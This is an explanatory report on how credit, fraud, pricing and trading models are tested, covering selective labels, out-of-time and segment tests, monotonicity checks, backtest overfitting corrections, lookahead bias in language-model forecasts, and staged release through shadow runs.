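An iBuyer can look up what a home sold for after its owner refused the offer. A lender, however, faces the selective labels problem because it learns whether people repay only if it lends to them.

In an invented example, 1,000 people with high debts applied for loans. Loan officers interviewed them and approved the 200 whose jobs seemed safest, and 16 of those, or 8%, defaulted. The other 800 would have defaulted at a rate of 25%. The officers' impressions are not in the data, so a model trained on the approved loans predicts an 8% chance of default for anyone with high debts. Because that is below the 14.3% cut-off, the lender starts to approve the whole group. The true default rate among all 1,000 is 21.6%, so the lender loses $5.12 on every $100 instead of earning the expected $4.40. Testing the model on loans kept out of training would not reveal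 the error, because the officers chose those borrowers too.

The model would do better if the officers had decided using only facts in the file. Its estimates could then be right for applicants like those they approved, and it would extrapolate only for other applicants, as in covariate shift.

Wrongly refusing people is harder to discover than wrongly approving them. Bad approvals eventually show up as defaults, but a lender that turns away a group of reliable borrowers may never find out. A bank that blocks a genuine payment may not find out either, unless the customer complains.

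One remedy is reject inference, which estimates how refused applicants would have behaved and adds them to the training data. In self-learning, a version that Kozodoi and colleagues proposed in 2020, the model itself labels some of the refused cases. This can help when refused and approved applicants with the same recorded inputs behave alike. In the example they behave differently, and a model that had learned an 8% rate would apply it to the 800 as well.

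A lender can instead assume that refused applicants are riskier by some multiple. If they are three times as risky as approved ones, the group's default rate is 20.8% and the lender should refuse it. If they are 1.5 times as risky, the rate is 11.2% and the lender should approve it. The decision depends on the multiple, which the lender can't estimate from its own records. Credit bureau records may show whether refused applicants repaid other lenders, but some applicants won't have borrowed elsewhere, and the rest will have borrowed on different terms.

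The more reliable remedy is to approve a small random sample of the people the lender would normally refuse. If it lends $10,000 each to 100 of the 800, a true default rate of 25% should produce about 25 defaults, give or take about four, while a rate of 8% would produce about eight. At the 25% rate, the lender would expect to lose $750 per loan, or $75,000 on the sample, compared with $600,000 if it mistakenly lent to all 800.

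The lender may wait three years for the sample's full results, and the economy can change in that time. A hundred loans can answer the question for the whole group but not for ten subgroups of ten. The lender also has to choose applicants at random, because the original bias returns if staff drop the ones who worry them. And about 25 people default on loans that the lender had reason to think they couldn't repay. The lender could reduce the harm and the cost by sampling only people just above the cut-off. At a default probability of 16%, the expected loss is only $120 per loan. But those loans would reveal little about applicants with a 25% probability of default.

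### What a default label measures

Even the labels a lender has may not measure exactly what it wants to know. In their September 2026 audit of the LendingClub data, Shoeibi and colleagues treated the default label, a recorded outcome, as a proxy for credit risk. How well the label reflects that risk can depend on when the file was compiled.

In a hypothetical portfolio of 1,000 three-year loans, 150 will eventually default. After 18 months, 100 borrowers have defaulted, 200 have repaid early, and 700 are still paying. A dataset that keeps only finished loans will contain 300 correctly labeled loans and have a default rate of 33%, more than twice the true 15%.

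This bias may have inflated LendingClub's default rate for 2016. To distinguish it from a real increase in risk, the researchers needed each loan's term, when it ended, and the date on which the outcomes were recorded, but their file has none of these. They also examined the month each loan began, but the patterns varied from year to year and didn't show which explanation was right. They had fixed their tests and thresholds before interpreting any results. This made it harder to pick a convenient explanation afterward, but it could not make up for the missing information.

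A lender can avoid the problem by using a fixed window, such as 18 months. It would count only defaults within that window and include only loans at least 18 months old. In the example, the rate would be 10%, and the lender could compare it fairly with other years. But the label would miss the 50 later defaults, and the lender couldn't train on its newest loans.

### When predictions change outcomes

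Predictions can also influence the outcomes that later become labels. Fu and colleagues studied this in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh using Zestimates, the home value estimates that Zillow publishes. A desirable home tends to have both a high estimate and a high price, so a correlation between the two would not show that the estimate affected the price. The researchers therefore used three occasions in 2019 when Zillow updated its algorithm and the estimates jumped, although the homes had not changed.

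When the estimate was 1% higher before a home went on sale, the seller asked for 0.733% more on average. Among homes with the same asking price, a 1% higher estimate raised the sale price by 0.081%. The algorithm then used these prices to value the same home and similar ones nearby, so its earlier estimates influenced its later ones.

These effects are too small to keep an error circulating. Suppose an estimate is 10% too high and the seller asks for 7.3% more. Even if the estimate for the next home rose by the full 7.3%, its seller would ask for only 5.4% more, and by the fifth home the increase would be 2.1%. An error would persist or grow if each 1% of error changed the asking price by 1% or more. The algorithm also averages the prices of several homes, so some errors cancel out.

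Real prices behaved much the same way. After the United States declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020, prices were unexpectedly high in some zip codes and unexpectedly low in others. The gap between them disappeared within a few months.

That is reassuring about published estimates, at least in three cities where buyers and sellers could judge prices for themselves. Errors in lending are less likely to be corrected. The lender never learns whether a wrongly refused applicant would have repaid, and a wrongly priced loan can make the prediction come true. If a model overstates a borrower's risk and the lender charges 20% interest instead of 10%, the monthly payment on a three-year loan of $10,000 rises from $323 to $372. The extra $49 makes default more likely, and a default would then seem to confirm the model's estimate. To measure this effect, the lender could offer the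 lower rate to a random sample of the borrowers its model rates as risky.

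## Testing a model on later and unusual cases

Developers usually set aside a random part of their data, train the model on the rest, and measure its errors on the part they set aside. This exposes overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training cases that won't recur. But both parts come from the same months, customers and economy, so a good result is weak evidence of how the model will perform on next year's cases or on rare ones.

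### Later cases

An out-of-time test uses cases dated later than all the training data. The training data should also be limited to what the firm knew when it would have used the model. Suppose a lender tests a model on three-year loans it made in January 2023. At that time, it knew the final outcomes only of loans made before January 2020, so the model should learn from those alone. Adding loans from 2022 would use outcomes that nobody knew yet. Fraud models need a shorter gap between training and test data, because cardholders usually dispute a payment within weeks or months.

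The choice of test can decide which model a firm picks. *Forecasting Out-of-Time Credit Scoring Model Risk* (Yoshida, Schiozer and colleagues, 2026) compares two models of default on Brazilian loans to small businesses, one trained on a bank's own loans and the other on loans from the whole financial system. It repeats the comparison for six banks, on eight dates each, and treats the model whose predictions correlate more closely with actual defaults as the better one.

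| Loans used for the comparison | Times the bank's own model was better, out of 48 |
|---|---|
| The training loans | 46 |
| Other loans from the same date | 42 |
| Loans from a year later | 26 |

On the later loans, the banks' own models won about half the time. Choosing whichever model did better on other loans from the same date picked the later winner 30 times. Simulating defaults from the average of the two models' predictions, then choosing the model that matched them better, picked it 34 times. With only six banks, the ranking of these methods is tentative. The same-date loans still helped by exposing two badly overfitted models, whose correlation with defaults fell by more than 40%.

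More complex models can lose their advantage over simpler ones over time. In *How Magic a Bullet Is Machine Learning for Credit Analysis?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Wang and Perkins compared tree-based models with logistic regression on LendingClub loans. The tree models had their largest advantage on loans made around the same time as the training loans. Logistic regression predicted better on loans made long enough afterward, although boosted trees typically still ranked borrowers best on loans made three years later.

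Complexity alone doesn't explain why models perform worse on later data. *DefaultGNN* (2026), a study of company defaults, found that gradient boosting trained on 2018 data deteriorated much more by 2023 than the researchers' own neural network, which also used records of who trades with whom. Some models also keep an advantage on later data. The new default model in *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) had an AUC 0.0078 higher than logistic regression's 0.8823 on later borrowers, though every model ranked them somewhat less accurately than borrowers from the training period.

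An out-of-time test covers only the conditions that followed the training period. It also leaves out some problems of live use, such as lost data and delayed calls to other systems, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out. A fraud team can imitate lost data by deleting a field from old payments, then check whether the model still gives sensible scores.

### Segments and rare failures

Testers should also report results separately for each important segment, such as a loan type, a group of merchants or options close to expiry. They should choose the segments before looking at the results, to limit false alarms. The main obstacle is that a segment may contain too few cases.

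Suppose a fraud team tests a model on payments it knows to be genuine, and counts a failure each time the model blocks one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n payments is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996.

| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
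|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

To show a failure rate below 0.1% in one segment, the team therefore needs about 3,000 cases from that segment with no failures, or about 4,700 with one failure. If the segment makes up 0.5% of payments, a random sample would need 600,000 payments to include 3,000 from the segment, so collecting cases from the segment deliberately takes less work.

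A failure rate of 0.1% can still do a lot of damage. On a million genuine payments a year, it means 1,000 wrongly blocked customers. Good models can also fail the test, since a model with a true failure rate of only 0.01% has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 cases.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, that they resemble future ones, and that the tester can recognise each failure. Three thousand payments from one weekend, or from 30 customers, provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent cases. One borrower's outcome cannot show whether a predicted default probability was wrong, so the lender has to compare predicted and actual defaults across a group. Among 3,000 borrowers with a predicted probability of 10%, it should expect 300 defaults, with a standard deviation of about 16, so a test of that size can reveal a calibration error as small as just over one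 percentage point.

### Checks that need no right answer

A tester who can't tell whether Ann's 25% is right can still change one input and compare the model's two outputs. If Ann's income rises and nothing else changes, her predicted risk should not go up. A rule that allows the output to move in only one direction when an input rises is called a monotonicity rule. Such rules also apply to prices. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a set price, and raising that set price should never make the option more expensive.

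A model can break such a rule even if its training data follow it. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) gives an example with five past loan decisions, in which people with longer contracts never got smaller loans. A decision tree can reproduce all five decisions and still offer someone with an income of $30,000 a large loan if their contract length is 9 but a medium one if it is 10.

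There are far too many possible pairs of applicants to try them all, so Sharma and Wehrheim developed a targeted search:

1. Put many inputs through the model and record its answers.
2. Fit a decision tree that imitates those answers.
3. Use a logic solver to find pairs of inputs for which the tree breaks the rule.
4. Try those pairs on the real model. If none of them breaks the rule there, add the new answers to the data, refit the tree and search again.

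Researchers applied nine training methods to ten public datasets, none of them about loans, and a targeted search found violations in 68 of the 90 resulting models. Two forms of random testing found violations in 58 and 42 models. One training method was supposed to rule out violations, but two of its ten models had them, and random testing missed both. The targeted search missed nine models in which random testing found violations, so a model may have violations even if one of these methods finds none.

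Some rules link two inputs. A payment 60 to 89 days late should hurt a borrower's score at least as much as one 30 to 59 days late, but *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) showed a model violating this rule on public credit data. With such a model, a customer who was a month behind might raise their score by waiting another month to pay.

Testers who change one input with "all else equal" have to be careful about what they hold fixed. Suppose an applicant earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,000 of it on debts, a debt ratio of 25%. If a tester doubles the income but leaves the ratio at 25%, the applicant now pays $2,000 on debts, and a higher predicted risk might be reasonable. To keep the debt payments the same, the tester has to lower the ratio to 12.5%.

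These checks can't show that the probabilities are right. The model that halved every borrower's probability in the earlier example would pass, and so would one that gave every borrower 12.7%.

### Building the rule into the model

A developer can enforce the rule in a logistic regression by forbidding a positive weight on income. A decision tree repeatedly splits borrowers into two groups and gives each a predicted risk. Suppose a split at an income of $50,000 would give lower earners a risk of 12% and higher earners 15%, because a few high earners in the data happened to default. The software would reject that split. If the figures were 15% and 9%, it would accept the split and, in one common scheme, set a limit at the midpoint, 12%. Further splits could not give lower earners in that branch a risk below 12%, or higher earners a risk above it. Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of many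 trees, so if no single tree's output rises with income, the total can't either.

In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) measured how much monotonicity constraints reduce accuracy in three popular gradient-boosting programs. The losses below are percentages of the unconstrained model's result, averaged across the three programs. A 1% loss would lower an AUC of 0.700 to 0.693.

| Dataset | Training cases | Inputs with a rule | Loss of AUC | Worsening of Brier score |
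|---|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| German loans | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |

A large consumer lender that imposes a few well-founded rules on its model loses almost no predictive performance. The LendingClub result is the most convincing, because Koklev trained on loans up to 2015 and tested on loans from 2017 and 2018. The Polish result is a reason not to impose dozens of rules with only a few thousand cases, especially if the firm needs accurate probabilities. The German test had only 300 cases, too few to distinguish a small loss from a small gain.

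A rule in the wrong direction lowers AUC much more. When Koklev deliberately reversed the rules in one of the programs, the average loss rose from 0.9% to 8.6%. Koklev advises leaving out inputs such as age, where risk may fall and then rise again.

### Stress scenarios and a real shock

To run a stress scenario, a lender raises unemployment or interest rates in its loan data, reruns the model and adds up the expected losses. This can reveal that the model's predictions change implausibly or not at all. A tree model trained while interest rates stayed below 5% has no splits above 5%, so it gives the same prediction at 5% as at 9%. Even when the predictions change plausibly, the model relies on patterns from calmer times, and only a real shock can show whether the change is the right size.

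An unusual case occurred in China on 17 November 2017, when the central bank issued draft rules that cut off much of the funding for online lenders and capped interest rates at 36%. *How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?*, the Bank for International Settlements paper, examines 343,976 loans that one online lender made between May and September of that year. About 22% of them had defaulted by October 2018. The monthly default rate rose by three percentage points at the end of December 2017, then returned to its old level within about a year.

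The lender had built its own score with decision trees from 20 inputs, including phone and online-shopping records. The researchers compared it with two logistic regressions, one using all 20 inputs and one using only the 13 a bank would normally have. The lender's score had the highest AUC over the whole period. The researchers also examined the default probability each model had given to people who defaulted in the two months before or after the shock. A fall in that probability after the shock means the model had become worse at spotting defaulters.

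| Model | Overall AUC | Median prediction for defaulters before the shock | After the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's machine-learning score | 0.639 | 25.5% | 25.3% |
| Logistic regression, bank data | 0.594 | 24.0% | 23.6% |
| Logistic regression, all data | 0.607 | 24.5% | 23.9% |

The AUC of all three models declined after the shock. The lender's score and the regression on all the data had ranked borrowers about equally well before it, but afterwards the lender's score ranked them better. The declines in the table are statistically significant for the regressions but not for the lender's score. The regressions' declines were only about half a percentage point, so these older models still ranked borrowers almost as well as before.

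The regressions and the lender's score each had an advantage in the comparison. The researchers fitted the regressions to the same loans they tested them on, but the lender had trained its score on more data. When the researchers refitted the regressions on 10,000 customers from 2015 and 2016, the score's lead still widened after the shock, which makes the result more credible. They also attribute part of the lead to the experience of the lender's staff, which another firm couldn't get by buying the same software.

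The result applies most directly to loans already made when a short credit squeeze begins. Every borrower in the sample had been approved using the score before the shock, so the study doesn't show how well the score would have worked for choosing new borrowers afterwards. A long recession, in which people lose their jobs, could change the relation between inputs and defaults in other ways.

*Predicting Credit Spreads and Ratings with Machine Learning* (2025) found that machine-learning models predicted Chinese credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, better than a traditional rating model did during the pandemic years of 2020 to 2022. The machine-learning models trained on a rolling six-month window, so they could adapt as conditions changed.

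*The Transformative Role of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Banking* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examines 4.5 million loans from a Chinese state-owned bank. After the bank automated its credit ratings, default rates on loans to small firms fell by 2.7 percentage points relative to large firms. However, the bank began in 2019 by replacing human ratings with logistic regression. It added neural networks and much richer data together in October 2020, so the study can't separate their effects. The study also didn't test rival models on the same loans.

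Wang and Perkins, by contrast, found that accuracy declined over time. The two bodies of evidence are compatible. A recently trained machine-learning model may well cope better with a sudden shock than a traditional one, but none of these studies shows that it would still do better if left unchanged for years.

### Simpler models and thin data

Comparing a model with a simpler one shows whether the extra complexity improves performance. It can't show that either model is good enough, because both may have learned from the same faulty labels. Options are a useful example because the simple model is unusually strong and the data are scarce.

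A bank that sells a call option loses money if the share price rises, so it buys some of the shares as a hedge. It can calculate how many to buy with the Black–Scholes formula, the standard model of option prices. If the formula gives a ratio of 0.5 for an option on 100 shares, the bank holds 50. A neural network can instead learn the ratio from past prices.

*Black-box model risk in finance* (Cohen, Snow and Szpruch, 2021) describes Ruf and Wang's test of a very crude hedging rule, which multiplied the Black–Scholes ratio by 0.9 for calls and 1.1 for puts (options to sell). With the hedge adjusted daily, the rule beat 14 of 16 models, including all the neural networks. With adjustments every two days, it beat all 16. The test ignored trading costs and covered only a single period at a time. Cohen and colleagues think neural networks may do better in realistic conditions, with many options,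 changing volatility and costs for every trade, but that would need further tests.

A large dataset can still contain few unusual days. A year of minute-by-minute prices for one American share has about 98,000 entries, but that year may have been calm. A model that minimises its average error on such data will fit ordinary days best. Yet the loss left over after hedging grows roughly with the square of the price move, so if a 1% move costs the bank $1,000, a 5% move costs about $25,000.

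Developers often add simulated prices when real ones are scarce. But the simulator is itself a model, as Cohen and colleagues point out. If it never produces sudden jumps, a hedge trained on its prices won't learn to handle them, and testing on more of its prices won't reveal the problem. Developers need to test the hedge on real prices from turbulent periods, including some they didn't use to build the simulator.

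When a neural network only has to imitate a slow pricing formula, a bank can generate all the test data it needs. The formula gives the target price for any input, so the bank can compare prices on 3,000 or even 300,000 cases from every segment. Such a test can show that the network copies the formula accurately, but the formula may still be wrong about the market.

### Independent validation

Bank supervisors expect people other than the developers to review important models. These validators can rebuild the training data from the original records, choose their own segments and check that the firm will use the model for the decision it was designed for.

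They can also set aside some later cases that the developers never see. Suppose developers try 20 equally good models on the same test loans, and chance moves each AUC by about 0.005. If those chance errors were independent, the best AUC of the 20 would be about 0.009 too high. The models share many errors, so the real exaggeration would be smaller. Testing the chosen model on the unseen cases removes this exaggeration.

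Independence doesn't give validators any outcomes that the developers lack, so they too have to wait for loans to mature.

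## Testing trading models on past prices

A lender may wait three years to learn a loan's outcome, but a trading firm often learns within days whether a forecast was right. The firm also has decades of past prices, and simulating a trading strategy on them, called a backtest, can take seconds. A researcher can therefore try thousands of strategies in an afternoon and keep the one with the best result, but a backtest is weak evidence that a strategy chosen this way will make money.

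Daily price moves are mostly noise, so a real pattern is hard to detect and takes a long price history to confirm. The available history is short, and nobody can rerun it to get more data. Even a real pattern can fade once other traders act on it.

### The best of many worthless strategies

Traders usually judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio. The ratio is the strategy's average return above that of a safe asset, such as government debt, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A strategy that beats government debt by 5% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

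A Sharpe ratio estimated from a few years of returns is very imprecise. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give the standard error of the annual Sharpe ratio as 1/√y for a worthless strategy, whose true ratio is zero, where y is the number of years of data. Five years of data give a standard error of 0.45, and recording returns every hour instead of every day doesn't reduce it. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, calculated that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years of data to stand two standard errors above zero. Holding large American stocks in equal amounts had a Sharpe ratio of about 0.6 from 2022 to 2025.

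Now suppose a researcher tries N independent strategies, all worthless, and keeps the one with the highest Sharpe ratio. On average, that ratio will be about

m(N) / √y, where m(N) = (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, γ is about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. For 100 strategies, m is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or 2.53. Dividing by √5 gives 1.13.

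| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 5 years of data | 20 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 45 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 1.73 | 0.86 |

*Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) describes a demonstration on random prices that no strategy could predict. A computer tried combinations of four choices: the day of the month to trade, how long to hold, when to cut losses, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best combination had a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 on the first half of the data and −0.18 on the second.

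Firms often hold back the most recent years of data for a final test, the trading version of an out-of-time test. This works only if the researcher uses those years once, because adjusting the strategy and retesting it adds to the number of tries. Even a researcher who never looks at the data may remember that shares crashed in early 2020 and choose a strategy with that in mind.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

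Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for the number of tries. It compares the winner's Sharpe ratio, SR, with the level that luck alone would be expected to produce:

SR₀ = √V × m(N)

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃SR + (g₄ − 1)SR²/4)]

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the strategies tried, and T is the number of returns. The skewness g₃ is negative if large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis g₄ is high if extreme returns are common. With daily returns, the formula uses daily Sharpe ratios, which are the annual ones divided by √252.

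Suppose the best of 100 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years, and the 100 ratios vary as much as they would by chance. SR₀, the highest ratio expected from chance alone, is then 1.13. With normally distributed returns, the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) is 0.79, below the usual standard of 0.95. The strategy would have needed a Sharpe ratio of about 1.87 to pass. If the researcher had tried only this one strategy, SR₀ would be zero and the DSR would be above 0.999. If the best of the 100 strategies had occasional crashes that gave its returns a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10, its DSR would fall from 0.79 to 0.76.

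A DSR of 0.79 means that if the true Sharpe ratio were 1.13, an estimate of 1.5 or more would occur about 21% of the time. It doesn't mean that the strategy has a 79% chance of working. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this confusion among five common mistakes.

The main practical difficulty is counting N, the number of independent trials. Researchers usually try many variations on one idea, which aren't independent. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) grouped 2,304 trials into nine clusters of similar strategies and got a DSR of 0.40. Treating all 2,304 as independent, with the same variance, would have lowered it to about 0.02. That strategy fails either way, but whether a stronger one passes could depend on how researchers group the trials. Researchers also forget or hide trials. *QuantCortex*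 (2026), a study of how to audit backtests, had an incomplete history of trials, so it reported ordinary performance measures that apply only to the strategies it examined.

Software can record how many strategies have been tested. Gencay had a language model, GPT-4.1, propose 100 trading strategies for large American stocks, and logged every one that the system tested. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on data from 2017 to 2021, compared with 1.15 for holding the stocks. Its deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR), based on 102 recorded trials, was 0.86, which was too low to pass. From 2022 to 2025, its Sharpe ratio was 0.18, and it returned 4.7% in total while the stocks returned 40.8%.

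A strict correction will also reject some strategies that work. Each of Gencay's five shorter searches found a strategy that made money in the later period but failed the DSR test. These strategies had Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, however, and simply holding the stocks over the same years had a ratio of 0.60, so none of them was clearly better than holding the stocks.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

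Another method examines the process of choosing a strategy. The probability of backtest overfitting, or PBO, is the chance that the strategy with the best backtest will rank in the bottom half of the candidates on other data. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, estimate it as follows:

1. Put the daily profits of every strategy tried into a table, with one column per strategy, and cut the history into 16 blocks of equal length.
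2. Take eight of the blocks and find the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio on them.
3. Rank that strategy against the others on the remaining eight blocks.
4. Repeat this for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks from 16. The PBO is the share of cases in which the winner ranks in the bottom half.

If every strategy is worthless, the winner's later rank is luck, and the PBO should be around 50%. The researchers suggest rejecting anything with a PBO above 5%.

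"The Probability of Backtest Overfitting" tested 8,800 versions of a calendar rule on 1,000 days of random prices. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and the estimated probability of overfitting (PBO) was 55%. In a second test, prices tended to rise in the first five days of each month. The best Sharpe ratio was not much higher, at 1.54, but the PBO dropped to 13%. The method distinguished a real pattern from luck, although a firm that rejected every strategy with a PBO above 5% would have rejected the real pattern too.

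The number of splits makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Bailey and colleagues put its sampling error at less than one percentage point, using a formula that assumes independent cases. But *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) points out that the 12,870 test sets reuse the same 16 blocks and are highly correlated.

The PBO also measures a strategy's rank rather than its profit. In Gencay's search of 100 strategies, the PBO was only 0.01, yet the winner's Sharpe ratio collapsed. Most of the other candidates were losing money, so the winner could stay near the top while earning almost nothing. Bailey and colleagues warned that adding hopeless candidates biases the result. Conversely, the PBO can be misleadingly high when all the candidates are good and similar, because the winner's rank is then random. Searching for the strategy with the lowest PBO is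 also unsafe, because it is another way to overfit.

### Information from the future

Neither correction can detect when a backtest uses information that nobody had at the time. Gencay deliberately included a strategy that traded on each stock's return for the following day, and it had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 and a DSR of 1.00. Testing it on later data didn't expose the problem either, because those data contained the same leak, and the Sharpe ratio there was 51.5. Sharpe ratios this high are a clear sign of a leak, but the results of a smaller leak can look like skill.

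Revised data can give a backtest information that traders did not have at the time. A government might first report growth of 1% for a quarter and correct it to 2% months later. If a database holds only the corrected figure, the backtest uses it too early. News archives have a similar problem, because publishers update some stories during the day but leave the original time stamp. Researchers can address this by recording when each piece of information became available and letting the simulated trader use it only from then on.

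Tests on past prices can also overstate returns when the data omit companies that failed. Suppose that 10 of 100 companies go bankrupt and their shares lose everything, while the other 90 gain 10%. An investor who held all 100 equally would have lost 1%, but a database of the surviving companies would show a gain of 10%. Gencay's list of 453 stocks had some of this bias, since it consisted mainly of companies that still existed. The bias favours active strategies, so their failure in that study is more convincing.

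Information can also leak between training and test data. Suppose a model predicts returns over the next 21 trading days. The outcome of a training case dated 31 January depends on February prices, so if the test begins on 1 February, the model has trained on information from the test period. Purging removes training cases whose outcomes overlap the test period. When a model trains on data from both before and after the test period, an embargo also removes training cases just after it. *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* (2026) adds that a strategy may carry open positions across the boundary between training and test data, which can also inflate the results.

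In walk-forward testing, a firm trains a model on one window of data, leaves a gap, tests it on the next stretch, and then moves both windows forward. This imitates real trading but runs through history only once. Combinatorial purged cross-validation instead trains and tests models on many combinations of periods. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) used 45 combinations with gaps of 21 days. A comparison by Arian and others, cited in *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025), found the combinatorial method better at limiting overfitting, though walk-forward testing remains the industry standard. However, the combinatorial method sometimes trains a model on later years and tests it on earlier ones, which no firm could have done in real trading.

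Gaps also use up data. Losing 21 trading days out of five years hardly matters, but a model that predicts returns a year ahead needs a gap of about 252 trading days, a fifth of the history. Gaps also don't correct for the number of strategies tried.

### Language models that remember the outcome

With a language model, the leak can be in the model itself. If a model was trained on text from 2024, that text may include what happened to share prices in 2020. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) mentions a company whose stock rose about 318% the day after it won a government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. A model that is given the loan announcement and forecasts a large rise may be reproducing the outcome from its training text.

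One way to measure the bias is to compare models trained only on text available at the time with similar models also trained on later text. In *DatedGPT* (2026), later text raised the Sharpe ratio of one model's trades from 3.20 to 3.65 and another's from 0.86 to 1.46. A third family of models, which performed poorly overall, showed no gain. The bias therefore differs a lot between models, so a firm can't subtract a standard amount to correct for it.

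Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, instead weakened the influence of memorised outcomes on models' answers, testing five models on five very large companies. In the period the models might have memorised, average returns fell by as much as 67.1% for one model. In 2025, the unseen test period, the three larger models' Sharpe ratios stayed within 0.10 of their original values. This should happen if the method removes memory without reducing skill, but five companies are a small sample, and models probably remember very large companies best.

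Hiding company names is a cheaper remedy, but it works poorly. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) removed names, dates and price moves from news about large American companies in the S&P 500 index. Three commercial models still picked the right company out of four from the same sector in 62% to 74% of cases, compared with a baseline of 28%. But recognising a company doesn't prove that a model remembers its share price. Restoring the names raised the correlation between one model's forecasts and actual price moves only from 0.026 to 0.029.

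The same study tested whether the forecasts could make money. The researchers wrote down their hypotheses and kept the price data for January to July 2026 locked until they had finalized the analysis. For each day, they measured how well a model's ranking of stocks matched the ranking of their actual price moves, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their own model scored 0.055 and 0.065 in two quarters of 2025 that they used for checking and selection, then 0.020 on the locked months, which was too low to rule out chance.

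Memory can't be the whole explanation for the decline. The result for a language model with a stated knowledge cutoff of April 2024, before any of the test periods, fell from 0.052 to 0.001 on a smaller sample. Either luck in the earlier quarters or a change in the market could produce such a fall.

The commercial models matched the overnight price moves, with scores of 0.074 to 0.077. But their scores for the move after the market opened were about zero, so the price had already adjusted by the time a trader could buy at the open. None of the trading strategies the researchers specified in advance held up after accounting for trading costs and the deflated Sharpe ratio. In a separate exploratory search, they found trading conditions with Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 on the 2025 data, but these also failed in 2026.

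### Results after the backtest

Firms seldom publish a strategy's live record next to its backtest, so much of the evidence comes from patterns described in academic papers. McLean and Pontiff (2016), whom Dehkordi and colleagues cite, found that returns to such patterns fell after the period the original researchers had studied, and fell further after publication. The first fall points to overfitting, because few traders would have known of the pattern yet, while the second suggests that traders are competing the profit away. However, Jensen and others (2023), also cited there, found that most patterns hold up once researchers combine the evidence properly.

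Gencay also tested a real trading system, the author's own rule-based system for trading gold. In a simulation, it gained 34% from 2007 to 2016, the decade in which it was developed, but lost 13% from 2017 to 2025, while gold returned 257%. The costs were also simulated, but the test did not involve a search by a machine or a language model's memory.

A live trial rules out leaked prices, because the future prices don't exist yet. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) had language models manage portfolios of American stocks and prediction-market bets as prices came in. Models that ranked highly in a general chatbot comparison did not necessarily trade better, so a firm can't rely on general test scores to choose a trading model.

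*When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that agents can trade profitably in real time, often beating a buy-and-hold strategy, though results varied widely between agents and assets. The agent it called most consistent gained 8.61% on Tesla shares, with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.39, and 9.45% on shares of the drug maker BioMarin, with a ratio of 1.96. These returns and ratios imply a trial of only two to three months. Over that period, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is at least 2, so neither result can be distinguished from luck, even without correcting for the selection of the best agent from several. A Sharpe ratio of 1.39 would be two standard errors above zero only after about two years of trading.

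## Releasing a model with limits and a way to stop it

A firm can learn some things about a model only by using it with real customers and money. Releasing the model in steps keeps the amount at stake small until the firm has evidence that it works, and a rehearsed way of stopping it limits the damage if the model fails.

### Running the new model without acting on it

The usual first step is a shadow run. The new model scores every live application while the old one still makes the decisions, and staff compare the two. This catches faults that a test on stored data may miss, such as a field that arrives empty from the website, or a fraud score that takes ten seconds when the customer will wait only two. It also shows how many decisions would change. If the developers expected 5% to change and 20% would, they should find out why before going further.

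A shadow run is much less useful for judging whether the changed decisions are better. Suppose a lender receives 4,000 applications a day and approves 2,000, and the new model would refuse 200 of those 2,000 and approve 200 other applicants instead. The lender will eventually see whether the people the new model would have refused repay their loans. But it never lends to the 200 people whom only the new model would approve, so it can't see whether they would repay, and any extra defaults under the new model would come from them.

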